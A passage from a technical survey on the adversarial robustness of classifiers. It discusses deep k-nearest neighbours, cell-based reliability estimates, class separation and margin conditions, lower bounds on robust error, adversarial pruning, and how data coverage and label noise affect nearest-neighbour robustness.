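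A counterexample is an error only if the whole region belongs to one class, and the clustering does not guarantee that even the data points in a region share a class. Suppose class A has data points at 0, 20, 21 and 22 on a number line, and class B has data points at 23 and 35. K-means can stop with these two classes as its clusters. The class A cluster has its centre at 15.75, and its points are on average 7.875 from the centre, so its region runs from 7.875 to 23.625. This region includes the class B point at 23, so a network that classifies all six points correctly fails the check. VAA avoids this problem because each data point lies only in its own region.

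### Deep k-nearest neighbours: a credibility for each prediction

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, search for neighbours among these lists instead of among the raw images. They store the output of every layer for every training image. For a new input $x$, they find the $k = 75$ training images at each layer whose outputs form the smallest angles with the output for $x$, and collect their labels.

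The nonconformity $\alpha(x,j)$ is the number of these neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not $j$. To judge whether a count is unusually high, Papernot and McDaniel compare it with the counts for a calibration set $C$ of labelled images that they kept out of training. The p-value of label $j$ is

$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{(z,c_z) \in C : \alpha(z,c_z) \ge \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|C|},$$

the share of calibration images that have at least as many disagreeing neighbours under their true label. The method predicts the label with the highest p-value. This p-value is the credibility of the prediction, and one minus the second-highest p-value is its confidence.

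For example, suppose four layers give 300 neighbours, of which 240 are threes and 60 are fives, so that $\alpha(x,3) = 60$ and $\alpha(x,5) = 240$. If 30 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of at least 60 and 3 have a nonconformity of at least 240, the method predicts a three with 4% credibility and 99.6% confidence. A five is even less plausible than a three, but there is little support for either in the training data. Credibility is informative only when there are many neighbours. With one layer and $k = 1$, the predicted label would always have a nonconformity of zero and a credibility of 1.

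The comparison with calibration data is a form of conformal prediction. For new inputs from the same distribution, it ensures that the true label has a p-value of 5% or less in only about 5% of cases. An attacker's inputs do not come from that distribution, so only experiments can show how credibility behaves on them.

Papernot and McDaniel tested three standard attacks on MNIST, SVHN (house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). The table gives accuracy on the attacked images, first for the plain network and then for deep k-nearest neighbours.

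| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 27.1% → 54.9% | 9.3% → 28.6% | 12.3% → 22.3% |
| Many small gradient steps | 0.7% → 16.8% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 6.5% → 13.6% |
| Search for a small Euclidean change | 0.7% → 94.4% | 4.7% → 80.5% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

The method still made many errors, but most attacked images had a credibility below 0.5. Under the two gradient attacks, the plain network often gave its wrong answers a probability above 0.9.

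These attacks were designed to fool the plain network, so they are weak evidence of how the method performs against an attacker who knows about the neighbour search. Papernot and McDaniel therefore also tried an attack that makes an image's first-layer output resemble that of an image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1. They found that the successful images were ambiguous or showed the new digit, and called for definitions of robustness that also refer to the training data. VAA is a later definition of this kind.

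Stronger attacks succeeded with less visible changes. The vote among neighbours changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for gradient descent. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) replaced the vote with a smooth approximation at every layer. On MNIST, at an $l_\infty$ radius of 0.2, their attack reduced accuracy from 98.83% to 17.44%. The attack by Papernot and McDaniel reduced it only to 88.91% in the same test.

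Most of the new adversarial images had a credibility below 0.1, but rejecting every input below that threshold would lower the accuracy on unperturbed images to 91.15%, which is poor for MNIST. It would also still let through 28% of the adversarial images at a radius of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3, even though the attack was not designed to raise credibility.

A year later, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) improved the attack and found that, on MNIST, it needed perturbations with an average Euclidean size of 1.75 against deep k-nearest neighbours. A separate attack on the networks alone needed 1.40 for an ordinary network and 2.83 for an adversarially trained one, so the neighbour search helped, but less than adversarial training did. Credibility was harder to fool, because making all the neighbours agree on the wrong class took an average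 perturbation of 4.03, which visibly added features of that class. Sitawarin and Wagner thought credibility might be a good filter on MNIST, but warned that a better attack could change that conclusion.

*AdvKnn* (2019) and *ASK* (2021) developed further attacks on classifiers of this type, and *ASK* also developed a defence. More recent work uses labelled neighbours to produce a set of possible labels instead of a single prediction. *DANCE* (2026) compares such methods by the size of their sets and how often the sets contain the right label, using deep k-nearest neighbours as a baseline.

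### Cells weighted by how often they occur in use

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, estimate the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. This depends on which inputs people actually give it, a distribution that engineers call the operational profile. They divide the input space into small cells and calculate

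$$\lambda = \sum_i w_i \lambda_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the probability that the next input falls in cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong.

They need a correct label for each cell to find $\lambda_i$. They make the cells narrower than the class separation, which is the smallest distance between data points with different labels, and assume that the true class is constant within each cell. A cell that contains data points gets the label of those points. If a cell still contains conflicting labels, they count the whole cell as wrong. If a cell has no data points, they run the model under test on random inputs from the cell and use its most common prediction as the label.

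They then estimate each $\lambda_i$ from random inputs spread evenly over the cell, and each $w_i$ by smoothing the distribution of the available data. In their main example, the inputs fill a unit square and the class separation is 0.004013, so they use 62,500 square cells with sides of 0.004.

A grid like this is impossible for images, because ten cells along each of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would make $10^{3072}$ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 numbers for MNIST or 16 for CIFAR-10, and divide the compressed space into cells. They evaluate only the most frequently used cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10, by testing balls of pixel values around images from each cell.

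| Data | Test error | Average error over cells | Error weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Synthetic, sparse | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Synthetic, dense | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The weights make a large difference on MNIST, where the errors are concentrated in rarely used cells.

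For the sparse synthetic data, the test error is almost ten times the weighted estimate. This is suspicious because the method assumes that the data are a random sample of the inputs in use. Under that assumption, the test error also estimates $\lambda$, so the two figures should be similar. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's robustness. Another possible cause is how empty cells are labelled. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, that answer becomes the cell's label and the estimated error there is zero.

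Zhao and colleagues justify the vote by assuming that the model does better than random guessing in every cell. This assumption is enough for two classes but not for ten. With ten classes, a model that is right for 15% of a cell and gives the same wrong answer for the other 85% does better than random guessing, but the wrong answer wins the vote.

The upper confidence bounds are also doubtful. For the unit square, Zhao and colleagues report a bound of 0.490%, but their formula and the variance they list give about 0.9%. The bound would be right if the listed variances were standard deviations.

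### Worst case or average

The data set with class A points at 0 and 1 and a class B point at 3 shows how the two region-based methods differ from VAA. If k-means puts 0 and 1 in one cluster and 3 in another, DeepSafe's regions are the interval from 0 to 1 and the single point 3. For the cell-based method, suppose four equally used cells of width 1 cover the range from −0.5 to 3.5.

| Classifier | DeepSafe | Cell-based error estimate | VAA at $\epsilon = 1.5$ |
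|---|---|---|---|
| boundary at 1.2 | both regions safe | 7.5% | 2/3 |
| boundary at 2 | both regions safe | 12.5% | 1 |
| boundary at 2.6 | both regions safe | 2.5% | 2/3 |

DeepSafe does not test the gap between the clusters, so it cannot distinguish the classifiers. The cell-based method gives the worst result to the boundary at 2, the only one with a perfect VAA. This boundary halves the empty cell between 1.5 and 2.5, so half of that cell counts as wrong whichever label wins the vote. The boundary at 2.6 does not divide the empty cell, so only the strip from 2.5 to 2.6 counts as wrong. Smaller cells make a constant true class more plausible, but they also leave more cells empty, so the classifier is its own reference across more of the gap.

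The methods also treat rare errors differently. Under VAA, a data point fails even if an error fills only a millionth of its region, whereas an error of that proportion in a cell adds almost nothing to $\lambda$. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extend the cell-based method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* and apply it to simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. They prefer averages because every practical application accepts some risk and hardly any model is free of errors in the worst case. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) likewise want testers to concentrate on adversarial examples likely to occur in use.

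This makes sense for accidental errors, but an attacker can search for a rare input that has little effect on an average, so $\lambda$ does not measure adversarial robustness. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) also treats security against deliberate attacks as separate from reliability.

The newest versions of the approach apply to language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failing. At a failure rate of 1% per task, this probability is about 37% for 100 independent tasks. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) extends the method to systems of several models. It divides the tasks into groups of similar difficulty, estimates each model's failure rate in each group, and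 allows for uncertainty about how often tasks from each group occur.

These groups have replaced the cells, but they depend on features such as the type of task instead of a distance between inputs. A task's group does not determine its right answer, so a person or an automated check has to judge each output. Zhao still lists local robustness as a problem that researchers need to solve. Local robustness here means how much a model's behaviour varies when users word the same task differently.

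## How far apart the classes must lie

SAA and the nearest-neighbour rule can require different labels for a perturbed input only if that input is within $\epsilon$ of data points from two classes. This is impossible if the class separation, the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, is greater than $2\epsilon$. If an input were within $\epsilon$ of both $x$ and a point $z$ from another class, the triangle inequality would give $d(x,z) \le 2\epsilon$. Every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$ therefore has a nearest data point labelled $c_x$, so the nearest-neighbour rule has full accuracy and full SAA on the data.

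For $l_p$ distances, the condition is also necessary. If two points from different classes are $2\epsilon$ apart or less, their midpoint is in both balls, and no classifier can be robust at both points.

The equality of VAA and SAA that Kim and colleagues prove needs a stricter condition, because it counts pairs with the same label too.

### A robust classifier made of distances

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang and colleagues prove that their classifier, which returns the class with the nearest possible member, is robust when the classes are separated. Let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all inputs that can occur in class $i$, and suppose that any two of these sets are at least $2r$ apart, which they call $r$-separation. The classifier $g$ chooses the class with the lowest score:

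$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\min_{z \in \mathcal{X}^{(i)}} d(x,z), \qquad g(x) = \arg\min_i f_i(x).$$

The scores change slowly. For any $z$, the triangle inequality gives $d(x,z) \le d(x,x') + d(x',z)$. Taking the minimum over $z$, and then swapping $x$ and $x'$, gives

$$|f_i(x) - f_i(x')| \le \frac{1}{r}\,d(x,x').$$

A function with this kind of bound is called Lipschitz, and here the constant is $1/r$. At an input $x$ from class $y$, the score $f_y$ is 0 and every other score is at least 2. An attacker who moves $x$ by a distance $\delta < r$ can raise $f_y$ to at most $\delta/r$, which is below 1, and can lower the other scores to no less than $2 - \delta/r$, which is above 1, so $f_y$ is still the lowest score and the prediction stays at $y$.

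In the data set with class A points at 0 and 1 and a class B point at 3, $r = 1$. The scores for A and B are 0 and 2 at the data point 1, and 0.9 and 1.1 at the input 1.9, so the answer is still A. At 2, which is exactly $r$ from the data point 1, the scores are equal. Yang and colleagues state their theorem for the radius $r$, but if the balls include their edges, it holds only for radii smaller than $r$ because of such ties.

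This function satisfies the Lipschitz bound everywhere, but the proof uses the bound only within $r$ of the data. Yang and colleagues therefore require only a locally Lipschitz function, which is easier for a neural network to achieve. Smoothness alone is not enough, because a constant function is perfectly smooth but lacks the gap of 2 between the right score and the others.

### Separation in image data sets

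Yang and colleagues measured the $l_\infty$ distance from each image to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance in each data set, and the last column shows the result when the training images are given random labels. Restricted ImageNet consists of photographs from nine groups of ImageNet classes.

| Data set | Usual $\epsilon$ | Training to training | Test to training | Training, random labels |
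|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.000 |

With the original labels, every distance between classes is greater than $2\epsilon$. SVHN has the smallest distance relative to $\epsilon$, at $3\epsilon$. The CIFAR-10 training images satisfy the condition at any radius below 27/255, which is more than three times the benchmark radius of 8/255.

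Yang and colleagues left out a few images to get these figures. In SVHN, one image appears twice, labelled once as a one and once as a five, and another image is clearly mislabelled. Removing these three examples out of 73,257 raises the minimum class separation to 0.094. In Restricted ImageNet, they removed three pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels (cat and dog) and two very noisy images. With the duplicates included, the class separation is zero and the condition fails at every radius. But the effect on SAA is tiny, because a classifier only has to get one image of each conflicting pair wrong.

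The condition is weak enough that random labels satisfy it. When the CIFAR-10 training images are labelled at random, the classes are still 0.125 apart, about twice what the usual radius requires, so a classifier with full SAA on the training set still exists. Images in this data set are far apart in $l_\infty$ whatever they show, and separation does not imply that anyone can learn a robust classifier that works on new images.

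The zero for Restricted ImageNet comes from duplicate images that normally share a label. Unless an evaluator merges them, the smallest distance between any two data points is also zero. In that case, no radius guarantees that VAA equals SAA, even though the classes are 0.180 apart.

To check whether neural networks can represent such classifiers, Yang and colleagues trained standard architectures on data that included the test images. At the usual radii, accuracy on the test images under attack was 99.98% for MNIST, 99.90% for SVHN and 99.99% for CIFAR-10. These figures don't measure performance on new images, but they rule out network size as the obstacle to robustness.

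### The margin condition

With noisy labels, data points from different classes can be arbitrarily close even when the most probable class is the same throughout a large region. Suggala and colleagues therefore state their condition in terms of the Bayes classifier $f^B$:

$$\Pr\bigl[\text{there is an } \tilde{x} \text{ with } \|\tilde{x} - x\| \le \epsilon \text{ and } f^B(\tilde{x}) \ne f^B(x)\bigr] = 0.$$

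Under this margin condition, the attacker no longer has to leave the output of the reference model unchanged. The adversarial risk becomes

$$H_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\bigl(f(x+\delta), f^B(x)\bigr) - \ell\bigl(f(x), f^B(x)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

and Theorem 2 states that every minimiser of $R + \lambda H_{\text{adv}}$ is a Bayes classifier. For the 0-1 loss, the argument is the same as for their Theorem 1. $H_{\text{adv}}$ is never negative, and the margin condition makes it zero for $f^B$, which also has the lowest $R$. Theorem 3 extends the result to the data point's own label in place of $f^B(x)$. When $\lambda = 1$, the sum is then one minus SAA, so any classifier with the highest possible SAA is a Bayes classifier.

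Suggala and colleagues give an example with two squares, one from −3 to −1 on the horizontal axis and one from 1 to 3. In the right-hand square, 70% of the inputs belong to class 1, and in the left-hand square 30% do. A large sample contains points from both classes very close together, so the class separation is close to zero. But the Bayes classifier changes its prediction only at 0, and the margin condition holds up to an $l_\infty$ radius of 1. The Bayes classifier reaches an SAA of 70%, the highest possible here. When Suggala and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 100,000 examples, the ordinary error stayed at the optimal 30% up to a radius of 1 and rose beyond it if $\lambda$ was large.

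By Theorem 4, if no Bayes classifier satisfies the condition, there is a value $\lambda_0$ above which no minimiser is a Bayes classifier. In Kim and Wang's unit square, where the two classes touch, shifting the boundary by $s \le \epsilon$ into the rarer class changes the objective by $(2(1-p) - 2p\lambda)s$. This lowers the objective when $\lambda > (1-p)/p$, which is 2/3 for $p = 0.6$. SAA uses $\lambda = 1$, so its objective is lower at the shifted boundary.

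The cost to accuracy can be small, though. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, studies the classifier with the highest SAA when the classes overlap. On a number line, let class 0 be to the left of the boundary $a$ and class 1 to the right, with densities $p_0$ and $p_1$ that include the class probabilities. Moving $a$ slightly to the right adds failures in class 1 at the rate $p_1(a+\epsilon)$ and removes failures in class 0 at the rate $p_0(a-\epsilon)$. At the best boundary these rates are equal:

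$$p_1(a+\epsilon) = p_0(a-\epsilon).$$

At $\epsilon = 0$, this is the condition for the Bayes boundary. Frank finds that the Bayes boundary and the best boundary for SAA are often within $\epsilon$ of each other. For example, take two Gaussian classes with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, where the class with mean 1 makes up 60% of the data. The Bayes boundary is at −0.20, and the best boundary for SAA at $\epsilon = 0.5$ is at −0.41. Moving the boundary from −0.20 to −0.41 raises the ordinary error only from 15.4% to 15.8%.

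Suggala and colleagues left open whether MNIST and CIFAR-10 satisfy the margin condition at the usual radii. They cite a user study suggesting that CIFAR-10 violates it at an $l_\infty$ radius of about 0.1. The training images are still separated at that radius, because the smallest distance between images from different classes is 0.212, which is more than twice the radius. A finite sample can therefore pass the separation test even when perturbations change the true class, because the perturbed inputs are missing from the sample.

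### Lower bounds from conflicting pairs

When data points from different classes are $2\epsilon$ apart or less, the conflicts alone limit SAA. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate this limit for two classes. Take $k$ images from each class and link every pair from different classes whose distance is at most $2\epsilon$. Then choose as many linked pairs as possible without using any image twice. Every classifier fails on at least one image in each pair, so if there are $M$ pairs,

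$$\text{SAA} \le 1 - \frac{M}{2k}.$$

The pairs must not share an image, because giving up one image can resolve several conflicts. In the three-point data set at $\epsilon = 1.5$, the point 3 conflicts with both 0 and 1. Both pairs contain 3, so only one of them can be counted, and the highest possible SAA is 2/3.

Some classifier always reaches the limit. By König's theorem, the largest number of disjoint linked pairs in a two-class graph equals the smallest number of points that touch every link. A classifier can sacrifice robustness at those $M$ points and be robust at all the others, since no two of the others conflict.

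Bhagoji and colleagues prove the result for general distributions with optimal transport, the theory of the best way to move one distribution onto another. Here, the best way moves as little probability as possible between points whose balls don't overlap. If that smallest amount is $C$ and the classes are equally likely, the lowest possible robust error is $(1-C)/2$. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also uses optimal transport, and derives explicit bounds from the geometry of the class distributions.

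Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images from each of two classes. In $l_\infty$, their lower bound on the error for MNIST was almost always zero until the radius reached 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. For CIFAR-10, the bound was zero up to a radius of 0.2. Adding images can only bring the classes closer together, and in the full CIFAR-10 training set Yang and colleagues measured a separation of 0.212, so conflicts can start at a radius of about 0.1.

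With Euclidean distance, their adversarial training stopped converging above a radius of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, even though the CIFAR-10 classes were farther apart. The largest radius at which training converged therefore did not depend only on the distance between classes.

### Conflicts among three or more classes

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the bound to any number of classes. With more than two classes, checking pairs of balls is not enough, because three balls can overlap in pairs without all three sharing an input. For example, suppose $\epsilon = 1$ and three data points, one from each of three classes, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. If the sides are 1.8 long, each pair of balls overlaps, but no input is in all three because the centre of the triangle is 1.04 from every corner.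 If the sides are 1.7 long, the centre is in all three balls.

With sides of 1.8, a classifier that chooses at random between the two possible classes in each overlap is right with probability one half at every data point, whatever the attacker does. With sides of 1.7, no classifier can do better than one third on average. A classifier without randomness gets one third in both cases. (The formulas in the paper for this example give the accuracy but label it as the loss.)

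In general, let $q_v$ be the probability that the classifier is right at data point $v$ under the worst attack, and let $p_v$ be the weight of $v$ in the data. The highest robust accuracy is the solution of a linear program:

$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad \text{subject to } q_v \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{v \in S} q_v \le 1 \text{ for every conflicting set } S,$$

where a conflicting set contains data points from different classes whose balls all share an input. Ten classes can produce too many of these sets to list, and leaving some out gives a lower bound on the error. This loses little at moderate radii. On CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million conflicting triples and 10 million conflicting sets of four, none of which changed the bound.

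Dai and colleagues compared these limits with models that have certified robustness. The best certified CIFAR-10 model had an error of 60% at a Euclidean radius of 1 and 80% at 2. The best MNIST model had 27% at 1.52 and 44% at 2. The conflicts in the training data don't force any error at any of these radii. The certified errors are for test images, so part of this gap could come from generalisation. But they also found a large gap when they trained a network on only three CIFAR-10 classes. Its error stayed near 60% at a radius where the lowest possible error was close to zero, and a classifier that always returns the same class would have had 67%.

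### Adversarial pruning

If points from different classes lie too close together for a classifier to be robust, one can remove some of them before training. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang and colleagues delete the fewest points needed to leave the classes at least $2r$ apart, which they call adversarial pruning. They then train an ordinary classifier, such as nearest neighbours or a random forest, on the remaining points.

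With two classes, the smallest set of points to delete can be computed from the same matching that gives the lower bound of Bhagoji and colleagues. For $n$ points with $m$ conflicts, a standard algorithm finds this set in time proportional to $m\sqrt{n}$. With three or more classes, the problem is NP-hard, but a greedy method deletes at most twice as many points as necessary.

Yang and colleagues interpret pruning as an approximation to the $r$-optimal classifier, which has the highest SAA under the true distribution. They define this classifier by choosing one region per class, with the regions at least $2r$ apart, to maximise the probability that an input falls in the region of its own class. At $r = 0$, this is the Bayes classifier. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) that, under certain conditions, nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers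 trained on pruned data converge to the $r$-optimal classifier as the data set grows.

On nine two-class data sets, pruning with $r = 0.3$ multiplied the average perturbation needed to fool 1-NN by between 1.2 and 4.7. Adding adversarial examples to the training data mostly made 1-NN less robust, with factors between 0.6 and 1.05. These averages include only test inputs that the classifier gets right, so they do not reflect any accuracy lost to pruning. The features ranged from 0 to 1, so the required separation of $2r = 0.6$ is large, and pruning to reach it can remove much of a rare class. A classifier that almost always returns the common class would do very well on this measure.

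### Accuracy lost without overlap

Overlap between the classes cannot explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy at the usual radii. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured 93.81% test accuracy after ordinary training and 83.51% after adversarial training at a radius of 0.031. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.84% of the training images without an attack and about 93% under attack. It correctly classified only 43.51% of the test images under attack, so its robustness on the training data did not carry over to new images.

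Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, closed some of the gap. With TRADES on SVHN, it raised test accuracy under attack from 58.1% to 63.2% and cut the difference between training and test accuracy under attack from 23.9 points to 6.0. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy under attack rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, but accuracy without an attack hardly changed and stayed about nine points below what ordinary training achieved.

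Robust learning can require more data than ordinary learning even when the classes are well separated. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves this for linear classifiers. For the distributions it considers, robustness can require more examples as the number of input dimensions grows, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy stays the same.

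The true classes may overlap even when the classes in the data are separated. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, judges rejected the original labels of about 7% of all CIFAR-10 test images after the images had been successfully attacked. So about seven percentage points of the attacked model's robust error may be cases where the required label was wrong.

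## Data coverage and label noise

When the classes are well separated, SAA and the nearest-neighbour rule require the same label at small radii, but that label can still be wrong. The data may cover another class too sparsely to include the part of it closest to the perturbed input, or label noise may have given the nearest data point the wrong label.

### Classes on separate surfaces

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell study data coverage without label noise. In their model, each class lies on its own surface, which has fewer dimensions than the input space. Handwritten threes, for example, differ in slant and thickness, but changing the pixels at random almost never turns one three into another. If the input space has $m$ dimensions and the surface has $s$, the codimension $m-s$ is the number of independent directions that lead off the surface.

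The decision axis consists of all inputs whose closest points on the class surfaces belong to two or more classes. The reach, $r$, is the smallest distance between the decision axis and the class surfaces. For two classes on concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, the decision axis is the circle with radius 2, and the reach is 1.

The reach is half the smallest distance between two classes. A straight line from one class surface to another crosses the decision axis where the nearest class changes. If the reach is $r$, both ends of the line are at least $r$ from that point, so they are at least $2r$ apart. The midpoint between the two closest members of different classes lies on the decision axis, so the classes are no farther apart than $2r$. The reach is therefore the largest $r$ for which the classes are $r$-separated in the sense of Yang and colleagues.

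An attacker can start from any input that can occur, even one outside the data set. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell therefore want a classifier to be right throughout the epsilon-tube, which contains all inputs within $\epsilon$ of a class surface. They assume that every input in the tube around a surface has that surface's class, and $\epsilon < r$ ensures that tubes of different classes do not overlap.

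Suppose that every point of the surfaces has a data point within a distance $\delta$. Their Theorem 2 gives two sufficient conditions for being right on the whole tube:

- 1-NN is right if $\delta \le 2(r-\epsilon)$.
- A classifier that is only guaranteed to be right within $r$ of each data point is right if $\delta \le r-\epsilon$.

To prove the first, take any input $q$ in the tube and let $p$ be the closest point on its class surface. Some data point $x$ is within $\delta$ of $p$, and any data point $z$ from another class is at least $2r$ from $p$. The triangle inequality gives

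$$d(q,x) \le \epsilon + \delta, \qquad d(q,z) \ge 2r - \epsilon.$$

The nearest data point has the right label if the first bound is below the second, that is, if $\delta < 2(r-\epsilon)$. (At equality, $q$ can be equally far from two classes, so the theorem needs a rule for ties.) The second condition requires $q$ to lie in one of the balls of radius $r$, and $\epsilon + \delta \le r$ ensures this.

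Real image data are unlikely to satisfy either condition. In the CIFAR-10 training set, images from different classes are at least 0.212 apart in $l_\infty$, so $r$ is at most 0.106, and unsampled images could make it smaller. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, every image that could occur would need a training image within 0.149 of it. Two different photographs hardly ever match that closely in all 3,072 colour values. The condition would also imply that 1-NN never misclassifies an unperturbed image, but it makes many mistakes on raw CIFAR-10 pixels.

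### The exponential gap in sample size

The number of data points needed to put one within $\delta$ of every point on an $s$-dimensional surface grows roughly like $1/\delta^s$. Halving $\delta$ therefore requires roughly $2^s$ times as many points.

Since Theorem 2 gives only sufficient conditions, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also analyse an example where they can find the necessary ones. Each class fills a flat $s$-dimensional cube, and the two cubes are parallel and 2 apart, so $r = 1$. An input at height $\epsilon$ above one cube may be $\sqrt{\epsilon^2+\delta^2}$ from the nearest data point on that cube, while a data point on the other cube may be only $2-\epsilon$ away. Ignoring the edges of the cubes, the requirements are

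$$\text{1-NN: } \delta \le 2\sqrt{1-\epsilon}, \qquad \text{balls: } \delta \le \sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}.$$

The first limit is $2/\sqrt{1+\epsilon}$ times the second, and this ratio is always more than $\sqrt{2}$. The ball-based guarantee therefore needs at least on the order of $2^{s/2}$ times as many data points. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, it needs about 2.7 times as many points for two-dimensional surfaces and roughly 18,000 times as many for twenty-dimensional ones.

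This comparison is somewhat unfair to training on balls. 1-NN is also correct within $r$ of every data point, apart from ties, so it too satisfies the ball-based guarantee. The gap arises because the guarantee allows any behaviour outside the balls. A network that extends its labels sensibly beyond them could need far less data.

Theorem 4 shows how much of the tube can lie outside the balls. Let $V_j$ be the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $j$ dimensions. The balls of radius $\epsilon$ around $n$ data points have a total volume of at most $nV_m\epsilon^m$, and the tube around a surface $M$ has a volume of at least $V_{m-s}\,\epsilon^{m-s}\,\mathrm{vol}(M)$. The share of the tube that the balls cover is therefore at most

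$$\frac{V_m}{V_{m-s}}\cdot\frac{n\,\epsilon^s}{\mathrm{vol}(M)} \approx \left(\frac{2\pi}{m-s}\right)^{s/2}\frac{n\,\epsilon^s}{\mathrm{vol}(M)}.$$

For a fixed number of data points, this falls to zero as the codimension grows. The theorem needs a stricter limit on $\epsilon$ than $r$, because a curved surface can also bend back close to itself.

For example, suppose the two classes are parallel squares with sides of 20 in a 502-dimensional space, again 2 apart. With a grid of 450 data points, every point on the squares is within 1 of a data point. 1-NN then classifies every point in the tube correctly up to $\epsilon = 0.75$, but balls of that radius around the data points cover at most 0.4% of the tube's volume. Nearly all of that volume is close to the tube's outer edge, where each ball contains only the inputs almost directly above its centre.

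The tiny share depends on the balls having the same radius as the tube. Balls of radius 1, the largest radius at which balls from the two squares cannot overlap, would cover roughly 70% of the same tube.

VAA has an advantage over SAA when the radius is large enough to cover the tube. At a radius of 0.75, both leave almost the entire tube untested. At 1.25, every input in the tube is within range of a data point, and VAA requires the true label at each of them, apart from ties. SAA would require conflicting labels at 1.25, because balls from the two squares overlap. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used the same reasoning to justify training inside Voronoi cells.

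### When an input can have more than one label

More data cannot make 1-NN robust if the labels are noisy, and Wang and colleagues show that a vote among any fixed number of neighbours has the same problem. They consider two classes, 0 and 1, where $\eta(x)$ is the probability that an input $x$ has label 1. In symbols, their robustness radius and astuteness are

$$\rho(f,x) = \inf\{d(x,x') : f(x') \ne f(x)\}, \qquad \mathrm{Ast}(f,t) = \Pr\bigl[f(x) = y \text{ and } \rho(f,x) \ge t\bigr].$$

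Here $y$ is the label drawn together with $x$.

Suppose that $\eta$ is continuous and strictly between 0 and 1 at $x$, and that the inputs have a density. Then, for any fixed $k$, the robustness radius of $k$-nearest neighbours at $x$ converges to zero as the data set grows. Any small ball around $x$ contains many disjoint smaller balls. With enough data, each smaller ball contains at least $k$ data points, so the $k$ nearest neighbours of its centre all lie within it. The votes at different centres are therefore independent. The votes at each centre have some fixed chance of being all 1s and some fixed chance of being all 0s, so with enough centres both almost certainly occur, and the classifier gives different answers within the original ball.

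If 10% of labels are wrong at random, 1-NN has a 99% chance of at least one wrong answer across 44 separate neighbourhoods. A majority vote among five neighbours is wrong only if at least three of their labels are wrong, which has a probability of about 0.9%, so it takes about 540 neighbourhoods to reach the same 99%. A larger fixed $k$ raises this number further, but the chance of at least one wrong answer still approaches 100% as the number of neighbourhoods grows.

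Accuracy falls slightly, because the nearest label is wrong for only 10% of random perturbed inputs, but an attacker can search for one of those inputs.

If $\eta$ is exactly 0 or exactly 1 throughout a neighbourhood of the input, no labels there are wrong, and a fixed $k$ is enough. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* likewise proves that when the classes are more than $2t$ apart, the astuteness of 1-NN converges to 1 at any radius below $t$.

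### How fast the number of neighbours must grow

With noisy labels, the number of neighbours $k$ has to grow with the number of data points $n$. Wang and colleagues prove that the robustness of $k$-nearest neighbours approaches that of the Bayes classifier if $k$ is at least of order $\sqrt{mn\log n}$ in $m$ dimensions. Ignoring constants, this is about 174 neighbours for 2,000 points in two dimensions and about 41,000 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They consider this $k$ too large for practical use and leave open whether a smaller one would suffice.

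Robustness needs more neighbours than accuracy because the vote has to be right at every input in a region, including the least favourable one. Suppose that the more probable label has a probability of at least $\tfrac12+\Delta$ throughout a neighbourhood. On average, it then has at least $\Delta k$ more votes than the $k/2$ it needs. At a single input, the count varies by chance by about $\sqrt{k}$. Over all possible neighbourhoods at once, the largest deviation is about $\sqrt{k\,m\log n}$, which is less than $\Delta k$ if

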